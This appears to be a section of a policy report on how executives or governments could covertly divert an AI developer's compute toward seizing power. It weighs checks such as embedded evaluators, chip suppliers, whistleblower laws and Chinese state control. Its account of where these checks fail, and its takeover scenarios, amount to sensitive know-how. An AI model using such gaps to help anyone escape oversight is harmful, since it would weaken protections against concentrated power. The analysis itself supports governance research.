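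OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's early work at Anthropic suggests that this access is worth having. METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But when METR published its own assessment in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic may well be right, but an executive with something to hide could give the same reason.

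Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither lets the evaluators stop anything. The evaluators might notice a secret project if they can read internal discussions and compute records, but their published aim is to assess models and risks, not to find out who is using the chips. They can raise an alarm as soon as something looks wrong, whereas the reporting deadlines in the state laws start only when the company itself learns of an incident, usually after the harm has happened.

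Google, Meta and SpaceX don't appear to have announced anything comparable. Google has let outsiders, including Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, test individual models, but testers using an ordinary connection can't see what else the company is running. The two labs that have invited evaluators inside both rent their computers. The integrated developers need such evaluators more, since no outside firm owns their computers and could act as a check, but they appear to have none.

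Bank examiners also show that access can achieve little if nobody follows up. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, had examiners inside Wells Fargo while the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Those examiners had legal powers that METR doesn't have. The regulator's own 2017 review found that it had known by early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices and had not pursued them properly. The regulator didn't fine the bank until 2016.

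### Chip suppliers

Nvidia supplies chips to Meta and SpaceX. Google designs its TPUs with partners such as Broadcom. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures both the TPUs and Nvidia's chips. These suppliers know roughly how many chips each developer has ordered, but they don't ordinarily know how the developer uses them after delivery.

A supplier can refuse to deliver more chips, which hurts a growing company quite quickly. Without new chips, SpaceX would have ended the year to mid-2026 with less than a third of the computing capacity it had. But a cut-off would not stop the chips already installed. Google's would keep working for years, and an executive would need only a small fraction of them for the projects described earlier.

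A remote off switch in each chip would change this. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. This is a strong objection. A single switch for most of the world's AI chips would also give Nvidia's executives, or whoever could give them orders, far more power than any cloud company has.

Suppliers have little reason to cut off a developer on their own. Meta and SpaceX are among Nvidia's largest customers, and Nvidia also invested in xAI. TSMC would be unlikely to stop making Google's chips because of a rumour about one project. Cutting off supply becomes more useful if a government tells suppliers when to do it, as under the licences that Heim and colleagues suggest. Even then, it's better suited to punishing a company that refuses inspections for months than to stopping a project already under way.

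### Electricity, customers and investors

A power company can see how much electricity a data centre takes from the grid, and could disconnect it in minutes. But it has no right to disconnect a site over what the chips are computing, and it can't tell from a large AI site's high power use whether the project is honest. Some sites also generate their own power. xAI used gas turbines at its Memphis campuses, so cutting the grid connection might not have shut those campuses down.

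Customers see even less. A Google Cloud customer might find capacity scarce or slow, but that happens anyway in a tight market. Advertisers pay for most of what Meta does, and in July 2020 more than 1,000 of them stopped advertising on Facebook over its handling of hate speech. Facebook's revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier. An attempted coup would provoke a much stronger reaction than hate speech did, but customers would probably hear about it when everyone else did.

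Investors get audited accounts, which show how much a company spends on chips but not which project used them. Shareholders can't outvote the founders. Lenders have a little more power over companies that need new money to build data centres, because they can set conditions before they lend. They could ask for an independent check of how the company uses its chips, as they already ask for audited accounts. This would help make such checks routine, but a lender who found a problem would struggle to act on it before the next loan.

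### Employees who speak up

Someone who works with the chips is most likely to provide early evidence. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme as a first step when the compute provider and the developer are the same firm, and California has part of such a scheme.

Its law protects *covered employees*, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for going to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague if they reasonably believe that the developer is creating a serious catastrophic danger or breaking the law. If a dismissed employee shows in court that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

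Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who files a report monthly updates. They must share these reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. This exception is one of the few provisions in any of these laws that account for wrongdoing by a company's leaders.

The new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for handling safety incidents, which usually excludes the capacity planners and site operators who might notice a strange job. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but a large job with an unfamiliar name isn't illegal. Contractors do a lot of the work in data centres. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes to the bill removed them from the new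 protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's final act has no whistleblower section, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, although earlier drafts had one. Federal securities law fills some of the gap by protecting employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An executive who secretly used $76 million of a company's computing for private ends might well be committing such fraud.

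A simple improvement would be to extend California's protections to anyone who operates, allocates or audits large amounts of compute. The law could also let them report a large job that is missing from the company's records, without having to guess its purpose. Employees have had trouble changing policy at Google, but one person with a copy of a ledger entry only needs to get a journalist or an official to listen. Within two months of the Guardian's report on Israeli military surveillance, Microsoft had disabled some of the services involved.

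### If the government is the one to fear

Every serious power to stop an integrated developer ultimately comes from a government, and that government's leaders could abuse it. A president who could shut down any data centre could, without owning a lab, demand that one hand over its best model or remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with a coup.

Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to misuse whatever access an oversight scheme gives them. They mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They also warn about relying on emergency powers, which require the president to keep declaring a national emergency. Anthropic lost its military business after refusing the Pentagon's terms, which suggests that officials would be willing to use such leverage in an ordinary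 dispute. The three state laws all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk.

This is a good reason to separate the power to inspect from the power to stop. One agency could hold the ledger codes and carry out spot checks without any power to turn off chips. If it found something, it would have to persuade a judge to order a shutdown, and the order would expire after a few days unless the agency could justify it at a hearing where the company could reply. Heim and colleagues also favour the trusted execution environments described earlier, which would give officials less data to misuse. These precautions would delay the response to a real emergency by a day or two, which is acceptable for most of the projects considered here because they need weeks or months of compute.

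It also helps if more than one government holds the records, because a president can't order New York's office to destroy its copy. If a state approves, developers may eventually be able to report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's. New York's act requires a company that does this to send the state a copy of every incident report at the same time. California's has no such requirement, so only the company and the federal government might know about an incident there. Congress could also override the state laws entirely.

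## How does the problem differ for Alibaba and ByteDance?

Alibaba, best known for online shopping, and ByteDance, which created TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, each have both an AI lab and a large stock of chips. Their leaders could divert compute in much the same ways as Google's or Meta's. But the US and Chinese governments both influence which chips the two companies can get, and the Chinese government can stop a founder's plans within days without having to win a vote or a court case.

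### Alibaba's chips, cloud and lab

Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head designs AI chips, its cloud business runs the data centres, and its Qwen lab builds the models. In spring 2026 the company merged T-Head with the cloud business, according to Alibaba (2026), and grouped its model labs with the Qwen consumer and office products. As at Google, the lab and the compute therefore sit in separate units under one chief executive. That chief executive, Eddie Wu, also took direct charge of the cloud business in 2023.

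Chinese labs have generally used foreign chips for training and domestic ones for inference. In November 2026 Wu told investors that Qwen was already training its next model on T-Head's chips, according to a transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). T-Head's next chip, the V900, is due to enter mass production in early 2027 with three times the computing performance of the current one. Alibaba would then depend less on foreign suppliers, though T-Head still needs other companies to manufacture its designs.

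Revenue at Alibaba's cloud unit grew by 53% in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue from outside customers grew by 64%. The difference implies that other parts of Alibaba also pay the unit for computing, which leaves a record of what each part used.

Alibaba's capital spending that quarter was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), up 60% from a year earlier (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*) but down from 67.8 billion yuan the quarter before (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Wu has warned that Alibaba may lower its long-term compute targets because of changes in export policy.

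### ByteDance and its landlords

ByteDance's lab is called Seed, and its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells AI services to other companies. ByteDance isn't publicly traded, so most of its spending figures come from unnamed sources. In December 2025 it planned to spend $23 billion on AI in 2026, including 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on processors, according to Financial Times figures cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). By May it had raised its 2026 capital spending budget by at least a quarter, according to Feng (2026), writing in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. Later that month it was considering spending as much as $70 billion, according to Aesop Academy's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg report.

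ByteDance could pay for much of this itself. It made a profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance uses about 20% of China's data centre capacity but leases most of it from outside operators, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). One operator, VNET, won an order from ByteDance for about 500 megawatts, VNET's largest ever, according to Cao and Cai's *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (2026).

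Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a VNET campus in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 123,000 H100s. It lists ByteDance as the chips' owner and user, but marks both as "speculative". If that is right, VNET can measure and cut off the site's electricity, while ByteDance keeps the records of what the chips do. VNET would have a weaker check on ByteDance than a cloud company has on its customers, and would be reluctant to use it against such a large customer. VNET also isn't fully independent of the state, since a company controlled by Shandong province bought about 42% of it in 2023.

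### How much compute they have

There is no good public estimate of how China's AI compute is divided between companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, which implies about a million H100e. That excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as well as smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025.

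Two estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* try to include everything. One counts chips and foreign cloud access and arrives at about 2.7 million H100e. The other adds up the work that Chinese AI systems do and arrives at 2.8 million, but the agreement may be luck. The second estimate starts with a minimum of 558,000 H100e and assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment:

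558,000 ÷ 20% = 2.8 million H100e

If the right share were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

Spending gives a rough idea of how much compute each company is buying. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Inner Mongolia campus at $8.4 billion, or about $68,000 per H100e. At that price, ByteDance's original $23 billion budget would buy about 340,000 H100e, and $70 billion would buy about a million. Alibaba's spending over the two quarters would buy about 260,000. These estimates could be far off, because the spending also covers ordinary servers and some chips provide much more compute per dollar.

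Power use is an even less reliable guide. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that an Alibaba site near Beijing has 32,000 H100e and 169 megawatts of power for its computers, which is 5.3 kilowatts per H100e. The Inner Mongolia campus needs only 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. The Alibaba site uses Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market. An inspector who knew only a site's power use could therefore be wrong about its compute by a factor of about three.

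### Two governments in the supply chain

Blablová and Rahman reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance still relied mainly on Nvidia chips. The two companies need permission from both Washington and Beijing to buy Nvidia's better chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed US policy on certain exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

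Beijing's decisions have been harder to follow. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying one of Nvidia's China-only chips. Two months later, The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. But in January 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200s. By November Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China.

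The Chinese state can thus decide which labs get foreign chips, and it presses them to buy domestic ones. Feng reports that ByteDance gave domestic chips a larger share of its budget partly to heed Beijing's call. ByteDance already buys chips from Huawei and Cambricon, and in June it was discussing buying at least 50,000 from a third Chinese company, according to SMM's *ByteDance ramps up procurement of domestic chips* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that the company has also trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

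Renting abroad gave ByteDance a compute owner that was closer to an ordinary outside company. Chinese companies need a US licence to own advanced American chips even in other countries, but until recently they could rent them. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a $2.5 billion cluster that Aolani Cloud would own and run. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, its 36,000 chips equal about 90,000 H100e. Aolani told the Wall Street Journal that its customers don't own the chips or have any claim on them. But Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware before the deal, so it would risk a great deal by questioning ByteDance.

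New US rules may end such arrangements. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced restrictions on chips for third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). For some kinds of access, the rules set a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An H100 has about 15,800 of these units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Malaysian cluster would be more than 100 times the threshold.

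Losing this capacity would hurt Chinese labs, since chips rented abroad could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to an estimate Chan cites. But the US rules depend on where a customer's parent company is based, so they would affect an honest research project as much as an attempted power grab. They also push Chinese labs towards data centres at home, where no foreign owner can see what they are doing.

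### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for capable models that cost little to train, has no large cloud business. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for the lab and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the US restricted their export. DeepSeek isn't a good example of separate ownership, because one person controlled both the lab and its early compute, even though they belonged to different companies.

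Liang has less compute to divert than Wu. Wu could take chips from Alibaba's cloud customers or shopping services, while Liang would have to take most of them from DeepSeek's own research and chatbot. A small diversion could still achieve a lot. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, equal to about 57 days on its 2,048-chip cluster.

DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so its leaders don't have exclusive access to them. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but kept those of its larger Qwen3-Max private. Publishing weights doesn't help outsiders see models that a lab hasn't yet released.

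### Who can overrule the leaders?

Alibaba's managers have unusual control over its board. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of 17 people in mid-2025, most of them senior managers, can nominate a majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing these rights takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. The Hong Kong stock exchange treats the Partnership's rights as weighted voting rights, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

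This resembles the founders' control at Meta or Alphabet, except that it belongs to a group that chooses its own members. Wu couldn't outvote his colleagues as Zuckerberg can, although several of the partners work under Wu. Six of Alibaba's ten directors were also independent in March 2026.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, stepped down as chief executive and chairman in 2021. Reuters reported at the time that he kept more than half the votes. If that is still true, Zhang can probably replace the current chief executive, Liang Rubo, but no other shareholder can overrule Zhang.

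One way the state gains influence over both companies is through *special management shares*, often called golden shares. A state-backed investor buys about 1% of a subsidiary and usually gets a seat on its board. In April 2021, such an investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed an official from the internet regulator as one of its three directors. In January 2023, another bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. These deals mostly concern control over news and video. Neither is known to give the state a seat on the parent company's board or a say over its chips.

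Both companies also have Communist Party committees, which Chinese law requires companies to accommodate. In a private company, the committee is supposed to promote party policy and make sure the company obeys the law, but it has no legal power to dismiss the chief executive. It gives employees who are party members someone else to report to, which could help expose a secret project, although the committee's secretary is often a company executive.

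### The halted listing of Ant Group

The state can restrain a founder without using any of these positions, as it did with Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, in 2020. Ma controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, and Alibaba owned about a third of Ant. The company was about to raise at least $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the world's largest stock market listing.

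| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | Ma criticises financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai and says Chinese banks have a "pawnshop" mentality |
| 2 November 2020 | Four regulators summon Ma and two Ant executives |
| 3 November 2020 | The Shanghai exchange suspends the listing two days before trading, and Ant halts the Hong Kong part |
| 10 April 2021 | The competition regulator fines Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) |
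| January 2023 | Ant announces that Ma's share of its votes will fall from more than 50% to about 6% |
| July 2023 | Regulators fine Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan |
| February 2025 | Ma attends a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping |

The listing was halted ten days after the speech, and Ma's majority of the votes did not protect him. ByteDance's founder, Zhang, had already received a milder warning in April 2018, when regulators shut down the company's popular joke app. He publicly apologised the next day and promised to hire thousands more content reviewers.

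Regulators had good reasons to worry about Ant. It had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks carried most of the risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi personally decided to stop the listing, but it is unclear how much he objected to the loans and how much to the speech.

The case is strong evidence that the state can stop a founder, but weak evidence that it would notice a secret AI project. Ma gave his speech in public, and Ant needed regulators' permission to list. An executive could move some chips to a secret project without speaking publicly or asking regulators for permission.

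### When the state wants the model

A state that can do this to Ma could also make Alibaba or ByteDance hand over its models and chips. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a 2010 law allows the state to requisition civilian resources for national defence. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and fight the consequences in court, but a Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse publicly, and courts would be unlikely to protect it.

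In the earlier model of two separate firms, the Chinese state would have a low *m*, because it would almost certainly try to stop a company leader who threatened it. But *q* would be close to 100%, because China's political leaders could use the company's models whether or not the company wanted to help. Alibaba and ByteDance executives are probably less able to seize power than their American counterparts, and China's political leaders are better able to use a lab for their own ends.

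China's rulers already have great power, so the danger would come from them rather than from a coup by a chief executive. A leader could use AI to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse orders, or one faction could use it against another. Employees who suspected this would have nobody they could safely tell. An executive who resisted might be treated as Jack Ma was, or more harshly.

### Does China divide power better than it seems?

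Some evidence suggests that the Chinese state is less unified than this account implies. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft survey, describes a central government that coordinates "a more distributed ecosystem" than the American one. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu and DeepSeek all build models and compete for staff, customers and chips. Kyle Chan (2026) told a US congressional hearing that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about a race to human-level AI. If he is right, they have less reason to pool the country's compute in one project.

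Different parts of the state also want different things. The internet regulator worries about what models output, the industry ministry wants to promote Chinese chips, and local governments want data centres and the investment they bring. Beijing's changing position on Nvidia chips may partly reflect these disagreements. An official who wanted to take over a lab secretly could have trouble hiding it from other agencies.

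Divided agencies can slow down a minister or a provincial governor, but Ant's listing suggests that they probably offer little resistance once the top leader has decided. The securities regulator cleared the Shanghai listing on 21 October 2020, then joined the other agencies in summoning Ma twelve days later. Competition between labs helps more, because a leader would have to take over several companies to get most of China's compute, although using the best model of just one might be enough.

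### What the companies have to disclose

Chinese rules strictly limit what a model may say to the public. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register the service. The technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it must not answer. The first risk on the standard's list is incitement to overthrow the state or the socialist system.

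The rules exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, which are the models that matter most for a secret project by the company's own leaders.

| | Chinese rules for generative AI | What Alibaba and ByteDance publish |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Security assessment and registration | Technical reports and some safety test results |
| Internal use | Excluded | No detailed framework that covers it |
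| Compute records | Not required | Spending at Alibaba, but not compute per project |
| Misuse by leaders | Not named | No specific safeguards |

Alibaba signed a set of voluntary safety commitments with 16 other Chinese companies in December 2024, promising to test its models for dangers and keep a safety team. But neither Alibaba nor ByteDance appears to have published anything like Google's or Meta's safety framework. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 gives the amount of training data, about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but not the amount of compute used for training.

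ByteDance has had a small insider case of its own. In August 2024 it dismissed an intern who had deliberately interfered with colleagues' training runs, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan. It confirmed the incident only in October, after rumours spread online that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips. ByteDance called the rumours exaggerated and said its main models were unharmed. Two-person review of changes to training code might have stopped the intern, but China's generative AI rules don't require it.
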